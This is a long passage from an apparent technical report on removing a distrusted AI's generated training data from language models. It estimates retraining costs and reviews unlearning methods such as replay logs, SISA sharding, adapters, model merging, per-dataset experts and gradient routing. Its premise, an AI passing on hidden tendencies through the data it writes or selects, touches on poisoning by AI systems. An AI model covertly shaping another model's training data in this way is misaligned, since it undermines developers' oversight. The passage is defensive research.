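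A model retrained from scratch also has to repeat its post-training. Fine-tuning is cheap, as the last row of the table shows for the amount of data that the largest K2-Horizon model used. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the hardware inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If the invented model's reinforcement learning took a tenth as many operations as the original run, it would add about $15 million at 10% utilisation. The developer can't save this money by reusing the old episodes, because the contaminated model generated them.

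Seventy million dollars is a lot for a repair, but it is much less than the model cost to develop, because retraining can reuse most of the original experimental results and staff work. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. An earlier study by Epoch AI put staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model.

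Retraining costs more for larger models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or 21 times the invented model's. Repeating nine-tenths of a run that size would cost about $1.1 billion on the same assumptions.

Many developers could avoid a separate retraining run by waiting to exclude the data until they train their next model. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the developer plans a successor with five times the computing, retraining the old model would take 18% as much computing as training the successor, whereas leaving the distrusted AI's data out of the successor would take no extra computing. The developer would still have to decide what to do with the old model in the meantime. It would also have to keep the old model's output out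 of the successor's training data, or the successor could pick up the distrusted AI's influence indirectly.

### Replaying a recorded run

In Case A, the checkpoint saved at the end of pretraining is clean, so the developer can load it and repeat only post-training, without the distrusted AI's data. If the other fine-tuning data amount to 330 billion tokens, retraining costs about $1 million instead of $55 million.

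An ordinary rerun of this kind produces a clean model, but not the model that the original run would have produced if the deleted documents had had no effect on training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025, revised 2026) describes a system that reproduces that second model bit for bit, but only if the developer recorded the run from the start.

A batch is usually too big for a GPU's memory, so training software divides it into microbatches, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights. For each microbatch, Abdullah X's system writes a 32-byte record containing the random seed, the learning rate, the number of the update, the size of the microbatch, a flag for the last microbatch before an update, and two codes for detecting errors. A separate list gives the identifiers of the training examples in order, but the log doesn't include their text. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters,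 the records and the list together took up 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of one checkpoint.

When a deletion request arrives, the system finds the first update that used any of the unwanted examples and loads the last checkpoint saved before that update. It then makes a new copy of the training data without those examples and repeats the rest of the run with the recorded seeds, learning rates and order. The system replaces each deleted example with a dummy sequence in the same slot, weighted zero so that it adds nothing to the gradient.

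Masking the removed examples' slots leaves every retained example in its original place in the run. Closing the gaps and packing the remaining examples into full batches would move every example after the first gap. Those examples would be batched with different neighbours, be processed with different random draws and may come at a different learning rate, and the run would have fewer updates overall.

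Two further rules keep the arithmetic the same. The loss must be a sum over tokens, not an average, because deleting an example would change an average's divisor and so rescale the gradients of the other examples in the batch. The system must also skip any update whose examples have all been deleted. Otherwise AdamW, a common optimizer, could move the weights even with a zero gradient, because it carries over averages of past gradients and shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

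To test the system, Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate masked run that still had the unwanted examples on disk. On Pythia 160M, a small open model, the two matched exactly for all four deletion patterns tried. On Pythia 2.8B, with a random 5% of the examples removed, all 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimizer's state matched. Both also matched on a Llama model of about a billion parameters with 400 of 4,000 examples removed.

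Two deterministic programs with the same inputs should produce matching results, as Abdullah X acknowledges, so the experiments test the record-keeping more than a theory. The two programs also share most of their code, so a bug there could affect both equally. All the runs continued the training of existing models on a single GPU, and the longest took under an hour. Frontier models train on thousands of GPUs that must combine their results. Computers round at each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Nobody has shown that this system stays exact under those conditions.

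### More than one clean model

In Case B, the developer has at least three ways to retrain without the removed data, although most writing on unlearning refers to "the model trained without this data" as if there were only one. The developer can mask the removed text, so that the model still goes through all 800,000 updates but learns from about 22.5 million tokens in each instead of 25 million. The developer can also repack the remaining text into full batches, which reduces the run to 720,000 updates. Because the learning rate normally falls over the course of a run, the developer must then choose between stopping before the rate reaches its final value and compressing the whole schedule. The third option is to fill the gaps with other text, which keeps both the batch size and the number of updates the same.

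Abdullah X measured how much such choices change the final weights of Pythia 160M. In all four tests, repacking the batches gave different weights from masking, as did removing the deleted rows from each microbatch without moving anything else. The size of the difference depended little on how much data was removed. When 20 examples from early in the run were removed, the straight-line distance between the repacked and masked models' weights was 3.24. When 1,013 random examples were removed, it was 3.19. Small differences early in training probably carry through the rest of the run. We can't tell from these distances whether the models behaved differently.

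Even the formal definition of exact unlearning, which compares distributions of models, requires specifying what the training procedure $A$ does with a smaller dataset, including how many updates it makes and on what schedule.

Any of these models is good enough for a developer that wants to remove a trait. An exact match is more useful to an auditor. Abdullah X, drawing on 2022 work by Thudi and colleagues, points out that weights alone can't prove that training never used a document. An auditor therefore has to check the training procedure. With a complete log, someone else can in principle repeat the run in the same environment and see whether the result is identical.

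Exact deletion also doesn't always produce visible forgetting. The Llama examples came from a benchmark about invented authors, and the model's average probability for the correct answers in the deleted set was 0.168 before deletion and 0.167 after. The training used a very low learning rate, and Abdullah X didn't measure the model before that training, so the model may have learned little about those invented authors.

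### How much a checkpoint saves

Replaying training from an earlier checkpoint saves time only when the unwanted data came late in the run. On Pythia 160M, with a checkpoint every 250 updates, removing late examples meant repeating 41% of the run, while removing a random 5% of examples meant starting again from the beginning. Random removal also required a full restart on Pythia 2.8B, where the original run took 3,183 seconds and the replay took 3,136.

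A short calculation gives the expected share for data scattered at random. Suppose a run has $T$ positions, each holding one example, and $m$ of them, chosen at random, hold unwanted examples. These $m$ positions divide the other $T - m$ into $m + 1$ stretches: one before the first unwanted example, one after the last, and the rest in between. No stretch is special, so each has the same expected length, $(T-m)/(m+1)$. The first unwanted example comes just after the first stretch, at an expected position of

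$$E[K] = \frac{T-m}{m+1} + 1 = \frac{T+1}{m+1}$$

If there is a checkpoint immediately before position $K$, the system must repeat $T - K + 1$ positions. The expected share of the run is then

$$\frac{T + 1 - E[K]}{T} = \frac{T+1}{T} \cdot \frac{m}{m+1} \approx \frac{m}{m+1}$$

Removing one unwanted example by retraining from an earlier checkpoint means repeating half the run on average, removing 20 means repeating 95.2%, and removing 203 means repeating 99.5%. These percentages hardly depend on the length of the run. Real checkpoints are spaced apart, which can only increase the share that must be repeated.

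In Case B, the only clean checkpoint is the random starting weights. Even if the AI had written only 20 documents in the 20 trillion tokens, a developer would expect to repeat 95% of pretraining. Masked replay would take the full $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 11% more than ordinary retraining on the retain set alone, because the dummy sequences still pass through the model.

The formula doesn't apply to Case A as a whole, because the unwanted data are all at the end. They are probably scattered within post-training, so the developer will probably have to repeat nearly all of that stage. Masked replay would process 2.33 trillion token slots, about 12% of the original run, compared with under 2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining 330 billion tokens. Replay makes little sense for reinforcement learning, because the contaminated model generated the old episodes. Reinforcement learning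 has to start afresh from the last clean checkpoint.

A developer that wants to keep the cheaper option of retraining from a checkpoint can hold back text from less trusted AIs until late in pretraining and save a checkpoint just before adding it. Some training schedules already use more AI-written text later for other reasons. For example, the AI-written share of Solar Open's training data rose to 64% in the later phases. The other way to avoid a full rerun is to split the data among separate models, so that a deletion affects only some of them.

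### Replacing two trillion tokens

Retraining on the retain set alone leaves the model with a tenth less data, and some of what it loses was useful. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models trained for long enough benefit from text that developers normally discard as low quality. Mohri studied models with ample compute but limited data, which is roughly the situation of frontier developers now. If even rejected web pages help such a model, the removed two trillion tokens of fluent explanation almost certainly did too.

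The simplest way to replace the removed data is to repeat some of the retain set. Going through its 18 trillion tokens 1.11 times brings the total back to 20 trillion and the cost back to $61 million. O'Brien and colleagues made up for deleted documents this way. Another source is the original web pages that the distrusted AI had rephrased. Mohri's result suggests a third source, the pages that an earlier quality filter rejected. Loosening that filter has an extra advantage if the distrusted AI chose which pages to keep.

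The developer could also ask another AI to write the missing text, perhaps by answering the same prompts. If that AI has 200 billion active parameters, generating 2 trillion tokens takes about $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, because each token needs only two operations per parameter and no gradient. At 10% utilisation, this costs about $5 million, plus the cost of processing the prompts and the $6 million for training on the new text.

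Finding a replacement writer the developer can trust is harder, because an AI from another company may have learned from the distrusted one, directly or through text on the web. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, the Z.ai model that wrote over a million of Nemotron 3 Ultra's fine-tuning conversations, often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. They think this could come from deliberate training on Claude's answers or from AI-written text on the web, and they don't put much weight on it. But a developer who can't tell which explanation is right also can't rule out that a replacement writer picked up the distrusted AI's habits in the same way. Older human text is safer, but there is less of it.

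Adding new text of any kind also goes beyond the retraining standard, under which the model is trained only on the remaining data. Most developers would probably accept that to get a better model, but they should then compare other unlearning methods with a model trained on both the remaining data and the new text.

### Models trained on filtered data

*Deep Ignorance* is a rare public test of repeating a model's pretraining without a chosen part of the data. O'Brien and colleagues wanted open-weight models with little knowledge of biological weapons, and used harmless but related biology as a stand-in for that knowledge. They trained one model on all the data and others on filtered data, with the same architecture and number of tokens.

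Their strongest filter deleted every document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178 that another AI had drawn from biology papers. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the shorter final phase, close to the distrusted AI's one-tenth share. The filter caught about 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 58% of the documents it flagged in one test set were on the subject, and only 44% in another set that included more ordinary web text. A weaker version sent flagged documents to a second classifier, which restored many of them.

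| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology stand-in, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology stand-in, answer options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. The general score barely changed, even though the filter had removed a lot of harmless text. This is encouraging for a developer with an imprecise list of the distrusted AI's documents, because it suggests that deleting too much does little harm. However, the models were small by current standards, and a filter aimed at one subject leaves the material on other subjects mostly intact, whereas a distrusted AI's documents cover every subject.

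Removing whole documents is also crude when the AI's text is only part of a page someone else wrote. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters by excluding individual tokens from the loss and, in one version, also hiding them from the model. The largest model with hidden medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both gaps widened as the models grew. They also note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents, so a distrusted AI's quoted sentences may be worth removing too. Token filtering could do this while keeping the rest of the page.

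O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred. Later work makes this durability look less certain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text for a model with a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

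Part of the difference must come from what each group measured. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends heavily on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while O'Brien's exam questions require particular facts. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested O'Brien's models and found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or even reverse when they rewrote the weights in an equivalent form. Leaving data out therefore makes a model independent of those data but doesn't guarantee that it will be slow to learn them later.

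The evidence is weaker still for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. A distrusted AI is more likely to have passed on a tendency than a set of facts. Retraining should still remove a tendency unless the model also learns it from the retain set.

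These results also affect how a developer should judge cheaper methods, which are often criticized because the removed material comes back after a little fine-tuning. If a model that never saw the material can also learn it from 100,000 tokens, quick relearning does not by itself show that a method left something behind. The developer needs to compare it with how quickly a retrained model would learn the same material.

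## Sharded training and exact deletion by parts

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the best-known way to split training data among separate models, in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They designed it for privacy requests, which they expected to cover about one training example in a million.

### How SISA works

The developer randomly splits the data into $S$ shards, with each example in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no gradients, so an example can influence only the model trained on its shard.

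The developer splits each shard further into $R$ slices. Training starts on the first slice alone, continues on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on. The software saves a checkpoint before it adds each new slice. To answer a question, the system runs all $S$ models and combines their answers by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. The rule for combining answers shouldn't be learned from the training data, because it might then need retraining too.

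To delete an example, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the checkpoint saved just before that slice, and retrains from there without the example. The other $S-1$ models stay as they are.

Most of the saving comes from the shards. With 20 of them, one deletion means retraining on a twentieth of the data. Slices save less, because the later stages of training cover more slices and so take most of the work. Stage $i$ trains on $i$ slices, at a cost proportional to $i$. If the deleted example is equally likely to be in any slice, the expected share of the shard's training that has to be repeated is

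$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\sum_{i=r}^{R} i}{R(R+1)/2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

However many slices there are, the average saving for one deletion is at most a third.

The result is exact because each model depends only on its own shard. Let $T$ be the training procedure for one shard, so that the whole system is the list $T(D_1), \dots, T(D_S)$. If an example $x$ in shard $k$ had never existed, the only difference would be $T(D_k \setminus \{x\})$ in place of $T(D_k)$. Retraining that one model without $x$ therefore gives the system the same distribution as training it without $x$ from the start, so both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero.

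This argument holds only under two conditions. The first is that the deleted data didn't influence how the developer divided up the rest. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems which group data by clustering can break this condition, because removing one contributor may change the clusters. The second is that the choice of what to delete doesn't depend on the trained models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) states this assumption explicitly. A developer that begins to distrust an AI because of how the finished system behaves breaks the second condition, since it would have kept the data if the models had turned out differently. The effect is probably slight when the developer deletes everything by one author, but the strict guarantee no longer applies.

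### Scattered data reach every shard

Suppose the developer has to delete $m$ examples, each equally likely to be in any of the $S$ shards. One deletion misses a given shard with probability $1 - 1/S$, and all $m$ miss it with probability $(1-1/S)^m$. The expected share of shards that need retraining is therefore

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^m$$

| Deletions | Share of 20 shards affected | Share of 1,000 shards affected |
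|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100% | over 99.9% |

Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, note that a batch of deletions reaches almost every shard once it exceeds about $S \log S$. For 20 shards that is about 60 deletions, or three per shard, which is also roughly where Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappear. In their tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

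In Case B, the distrusted AI wrote about two billion documents, if they average 1,000 tokens each. The first slice of every shard would contain some of them, so the developer would have to retrain all 20 models from the start on the remaining 18 trillion tokens. If each model were as large as the original, this would take the same $2.16 \times 10^{25}$ operations as retraining a single model. Adding shards wouldn't help, because the developer would need over 100 million of them to expect even one without any of the AI's text. Each would hold fewer than 200,000 tokens, roughly one long novel.

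### Sharding by author

The amount of retraining is very different if the developer assigns data to shards by author. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a similar case, a company with customers in three countries. Customers in one country supplied 10% of the data and were five to ten times as likely as the others to request deletion. Grouping examples by how likely they were to be deleted reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy at reading house numbers from photographs fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

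The distrusted AI's two trillion tokens would fill two of 20 equal shards. The developer could switch off the two models trained on those shards and keep the other 18, which are exactly what it would have trained without that AI's data, so the deletion would need no retraining. This is the simplest form of Case C, and a later variant puts the removable parts inside one model. In either form, the developer has to separate the sources before it knows which will prove untrustworthy. In practice, it would have to give every AI contributor its own shard, including contributors with too little text to train a useful model. Separating text by author also doesn't remove documents that the distrusted AI selected or graded but didn't write.

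Grouping data by subject is less useful here. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, placed similar examples in the same shard, so a typical request affected between two and five shards out of ten instead of eight or nine. This works well for requests such as deleting all the pictures of cats. But the distrusted AI's writing on tax law, Python and medieval history would end up in different shards, alongside everyone else's writing on the same subjects.

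They also let the unaffected models help train the affected ones, which recovered some accuracy but meant the models were no longer isolated from each other's data. If model 1 helps train model 2 and the developer later deletes data from shard 1, it must also retrain model 2 and any model that model 2 has helped train. Modern post-training routinely creates such links. If the combined system generated the answers used in reinforcement learning, every model would learn from all the others, so a single deletion would require retraining them all.

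### The price in quality

Each model in a 20-shard system learns from only a twentieth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues found that on simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, sharding made little difference to accuracy up to about 20 shards, but with more shards accuracy dropped by more than 5 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a single model classified 76.15% of images correctly, and sharding reduced this by 18.76 percentage points on average. They attributed the loss mainly to each shard having few examples of each category.

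Accuracy fell much less when every model started from the same pretrained network. With ten shards, it fell by about 4 points on a dataset with 100 categories. But SISA can't remove the influence of data used to train that shared network.

Results with language models depend on how the developer divides the data. *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) describes a system with a separate model for each kind of text, such as scientific or legal writing. With 64 kinds of text, the system performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 2.5 times as much compute. Models trained on random splits of the data didn't perform well together. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reported that models specialised in this way predicted text better than a single model in every group of documents tested, by 2.2% on average.

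These results are less useful to the developer than they seem. The specialised models branch off from a model that has already trained on other text, so deleting one leaves behind whatever the shared model learned. They also specialise by subject, whereas a model trained on the text of a distrusted AI that wrote about everything would be another generalist. The gains from splitting data by subject may therefore not carry over to splitting it by author.

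At frontier scale, each of 20 models with 200 billion active parameters would train on 5 tokens per active parameter instead of 100. Accuracy would fall most on rare facts. If a fact appears in only one shard, the model trained on that shard may learn it, but the other 19 would outvote it. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, also point out that a SISA system with $n$ models costs $n$ times as much to run, which studies of unlearning had generally ignored. The invented developer would pay 20 times as much for every token its system generated, to prepare for a deletion it might never need. Twenty models of 10 billion active parameters each would cost no more to run than the original, but each would be far less capable. These drawbacks are probably reason enough for developers not to build frontier models this way.

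### Exact deletion of fine-tuning data

Splitting only the fine-tuning data reduces quality less than splitting all the training data, because training on each part starts from an already capable base model. Three methods take this approach. None of them can remove anything from the base model, so they suit Case A, where the base model is clean. In Case B, they could delete the distrusted AI's fine-tuning data exactly, but its influence from pretraining would remain. The deletion might even make that influence more visible if it also undid fine-tuning that had been suppressing an unwanted behavior.

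#### Adapters that the developer can switch off

In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) present S3T, which keeps SISA's shards and slices but trains small LoRA corrections instead of whole models. Training begins with the correction to the model's last layer, using only slice 1. The software then freezes that correction and trains the one for the layer before it on slices 1 and 2, and so on. The correction trained at stage $i$ therefore depends only on slices 1 to $i$. If someone requests the deletion of an example in slice 3, the developer switches off the corrections from stage 3 onwards and keeps the first two. This is immediate and requires no retraining, though the model loses some of what it learned from the other slices.

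A deletion from slice 1 would switch off every correction. S3T therefore trains several versions of each model with the slices in different orders, and after each deletion it uses the version that retains the most slices. With $L$ slices, $L$ orders are enough to maximize the number of deletions the system can handle.

Training layer by layer did little harm to quality. On a general knowledge test, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 51.6% with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. In the deletion experiments, which used image classifiers, S3T with 5 shards, 32 slices and 8 orders handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before the developer had to start again. That helps when privacy requests arrive a few at a time, but not when billions of documents must be deleted at once. In Case A, if the distrusted AI's data were in every slice, S3T would have to switch off every correction,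 leaving only the pretrained model.

S3T works better if the developer has some idea which sources are risky, because the developer can then put the data it is more likely to delete in later slices, where deletion switches off fewer corrections. A developer that put all the AI-written data last could remove it and keep everything learned from the human-written data. However, S3T's tests on language models used a small set of instructions, and nobody has shown that such corrections could hold what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

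#### Merging separately trained models

Kuo and colleagues fine-tune a separate copy of the base model for each contributor, which they call a task. The task vector $\tau_c$ is the difference between copy $c$'s weights and the base weights $\theta_0$. Adding all the task vectors to the base gives a single merged model:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_c \tau_c$$

The developer discards the copies. To delete contributor $u$'s data, it retrains that contributor's copy with the same random seeds in an identical computing environment, then subtracts the resulting task vector $\tau_u$. The deletion is exact because no contributor's data affected any other contributor's task vector.

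Plain merging fails when there are many contributors, because their changes interfere with each other. After 200 merges on a set of questions about invented authors, the model did no better than it had before fine-tuning. Earlier researchers dealt with this by storing a mask for each task that selects the merged model's weights relevant to that task. But they computed each mask partly from the merged model, so every deletion changed all the masks and required retraining every copy.

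SIFT-Masks avoids this by choosing a random direction, up or down, for every weight before any training starts. Each copy can move a weight only in that direction or leave it unchanged. The mask records which weights moved, so it depends only on that contributor's data. On the invented authors, the merged model with masks gave the right answers with 99% probability. The largest test merged adapters for 2,500 Reddit users on a base model of 700 million parameters. SIFT-Masks classified their comments with 82% accuracy, compared with 59% for plain merging and 74% for one model fine-tuned on everyone's data. Storing 2,500 separate adapters gave 86% but took up 95 gigabytes instead of 3.

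SIFT-Masks uses up to 250 times less compute for unlearning than other merging methods when 500 tasks are deleted one at a time. A method that has to train on every remaining task after each deletion goes through $499 + 498 + \dots + 1$, or about 125,000 tasks, whereas SIFT-Masks goes through about 500. Removing a distrusted AI's data is a single large deletion, so the saving is much smaller. To remove 50 of the 500 tasks at once, SIFT-Masks would retrain 50 tasks, while starting again would mean training on 450, nine times as many.

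The comparison reverses in Case A. Recomputing the distrusted AI's task vector would cost about $6 million, because it means training on its two trillion tokens again, while fine-tuning from the clean checkpoint on the other 330 billion tokens would cost about $1 million. The developer could avoid recomputing the vector by saving it in advance, which is practical for one large contributor. The masks would also be hard to use in a general chatbot, because the system has to match each question to a contributor's task, and most questions don't belong to any.

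#### Examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The developer can then delete an example by leaving it out of future prompts, but must also choose the remaining examples as if the deleted one had never existed.

ERASE, a method by Muresanu and colleagues, groups similar examples and shows the model the one nearest the centre of each group. It rounds the centres to a grid so that removing one example rarely moves them. The expected work of checking whether they have moved doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. On 15 difficult language tasks with Meta's LLaMA, two to four examples chosen this way often matched fine-tuning with SISA, though on some tasks they did much worse.

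Deletion costs almost nothing, but the examples make every prompt longer. Let $U$ be the cost of a deletion under ordinary fine-tuning and $\Delta I$ the extra cost of each query with examples. In-context learning is cheaper as long as the number of queries per deletion stays below

$$\frac{U}{\Delta I}$$

On a sports task, $U$ was $7.1 \times 10^{13}$ operations and two examples added $1.37 \times 10^{10}$ per query, so the limit was about 5,200 queries. For the invented model, repeating fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens takes $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and 1,000 extra tokens in a prompt take $4 \times 10^{14}$. The limit would be about a billion queries, but a thousand tokens of examples can't replace 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning. In-context learning is more realistic for a narrow task, where a developer could show the model a distrusted AI's worked examples without training on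 them.

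## Confining AI-generated data to removable parts of the model

Running 20 separate models costs too much. The more practical form of Case C applies the same idea inside a single model. The developer reserves some of the weights for one AI's text and trains the rest on other data. If the developer later distrusts that AI, it deletes the reserved weights.

### A separate expert for each dataset

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, every layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together, so any expert can learn from any source.

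In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) instead trained each expert on a different dataset. They began with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. To add a dataset, its owner copies the model's feed-forward networks and trains only the copy, on 50 billion tokens of the new data. The original "public" expert and the attention layers stay frozen but active, so the new expert learns to work alongside them. In a stripped-down version of the system, leaving out this coordination lowered the average score from 44.4 to 38.8.

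The router holds a vector $r_i$ for each expert $M_i$. If the vector $x$ represents a token inside the model, then $r_i \cdot x$ is expert $i$'s score, and the layer's output is a weighted sum over the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i\, M_i(x)$$

The weights $p_i$ come from the scores. Each $r_i$ starts as an average numerical summary of documents from dataset $i$, and the dataset's owner then trains it together with the expert $M_i$. To remove a dataset, a developer deletes $M_i$ and $r_i$.

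The full FlexOlmo system has a public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active because four experts process each token. On 31 tasks it averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. Keeping the data apart lowered the score in a smaller test with four experts. FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the same data scored 51.5, though with twice the compute. With equal compute and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3.

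Shi and colleagues tested removal by switching off the news expert. The model became worse at writing news and barely changed on other tasks. Without the news dataset, the public model scored 76.0 at news writing, against 80.7 for the full system. Most of the skill therefore came from other text and would remain after the deletion, as it would in a model retrained without the news dataset.

Deleting an expert is exact if nothing that remains depends on its data. The shared public model depends only on the public text, and every other expert depends only on the public model and its own dataset, so deletion leaves the model that the developer would have built without the deleted dataset. This argument fails if the shared model was also trained on some of the deleted data. FlexOlmo's public text came from a web crawl after a classifier had separated out the news articles, so any articles the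 classifier missed still influence the model after the news expert is deleted. A distrusted AI's text could also enter the shared model through a web crawl, if strangers had posted it online.

The argument also fails if the data influenced the router. Shi and colleagues offer an optional last step that tunes all the router's vectors together on public documents resembling each owner's data. A classifier trained on the owner's data chooses those documents, so a deleted dataset could still affect how the model uses the remaining experts. Without this step, the average score was 51.3 instead of 52.4. A developer could skip the step with little loss in performance, or repeat it after each deletion.

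### Separate experts in post-training

Freezing the shared layers works less well after pretraining. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model new experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own subject, barely better than a model with no such training. It scored 46.4 once they unfroze the input and output layers, which had to handle new special tokens. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until they unfroze the attention layers as well.

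Each expert therefore had its own altered version of the shared layers. Morrison and colleagues averaged these versions and trained a router on a sample of fine-tuning data from every subject. The combined model scored 49.1 overall. Repeating post-training on all the data together gave 47.8, and repeating the late stage of pretraining as well gave 50.5.

Switching off one of these experts isn't exact unlearning, because its data also influenced the averaged shared layers and the router. But a developer that had kept every version of those layers could average them again without that expert's version and retrain the router, which used only 5% of the fine-tuning data. The deletion would then be exact if the distrusted AI wrote none of the general fine-tuning data that all the experts share. The researchers added experts one at a time, so their results suggest how removing one would affect the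 model. Without the safety expert, the model scored 74.9 on safety instead of 94.0, while its scores on mathematics and code were within two points of the full model's. This approach could suit a developer that expects a problem like Case A and gives each teacher model's data its own expert.

### Routing gradients inside one network

Extra experts increase the computing resources needed to run a model. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead reserves a small part of a network and trains the whole network in one run. Labels on the data determine which weights each update can change.

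Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and a few dozen of the feed-forward network's internal units. They handled three kinds of text differently during training.

| Text | Reserved part while the model reads it | Weights that the update changes |
|---|---|---|
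| Labelled as forget set | On | The reserved part only |
| Labelled as retain set | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

For text in the forget set, the software computes the gradient for the whole network, then sets it to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. For text labelled as part of the retain set, it switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

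The main test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. Shilov and colleagues labelled a tenth of the other articles as data to retain and left the rest unlabelled. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles, replacing the missing text with more of what remained. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to predict the same text equally well.

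| Subject of the test text | Biology filtered out | Related subjects filtered out too | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one. The 5% in the last cell is the method's penalty on general knowledge, which the paper gives elsewhere as 6%. SGTM removed more biology than leaving out the biology articles did, because the reserved part also absorbed biology from articles on other subjects. This extra removal is an advantage for a developer worried about biological weapons, but it is an error by the retraining standard, because a model trained without the biology articles would do better than this one on biology and much better on medicine and chemistry.

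The deletion was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an even mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens of biology after SGTM, 85 million for the model trained without the biology articles, and only 13 million after RMU, which disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject. The 92 million tokens amount to about two-thirds of all the biology in the training set, so the model was relearning the subject more than recovering hidden knowledge. A second comparison, with filtered models of equal general ability, was slightly less favourable because SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first than that of the model filtered for biology alone, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

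### Text that nobody labelled

Missing labels do less damage to gradient routing than to filtering. In another test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, this leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and larger models leaked less.

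The likely explanation is that the labelled Spanish first trains the reserved part to process Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish then mostly changes those same weights. Measured gradient sizes support this, though less clearly for the rest of the network, which received updates of similar size from both languages.

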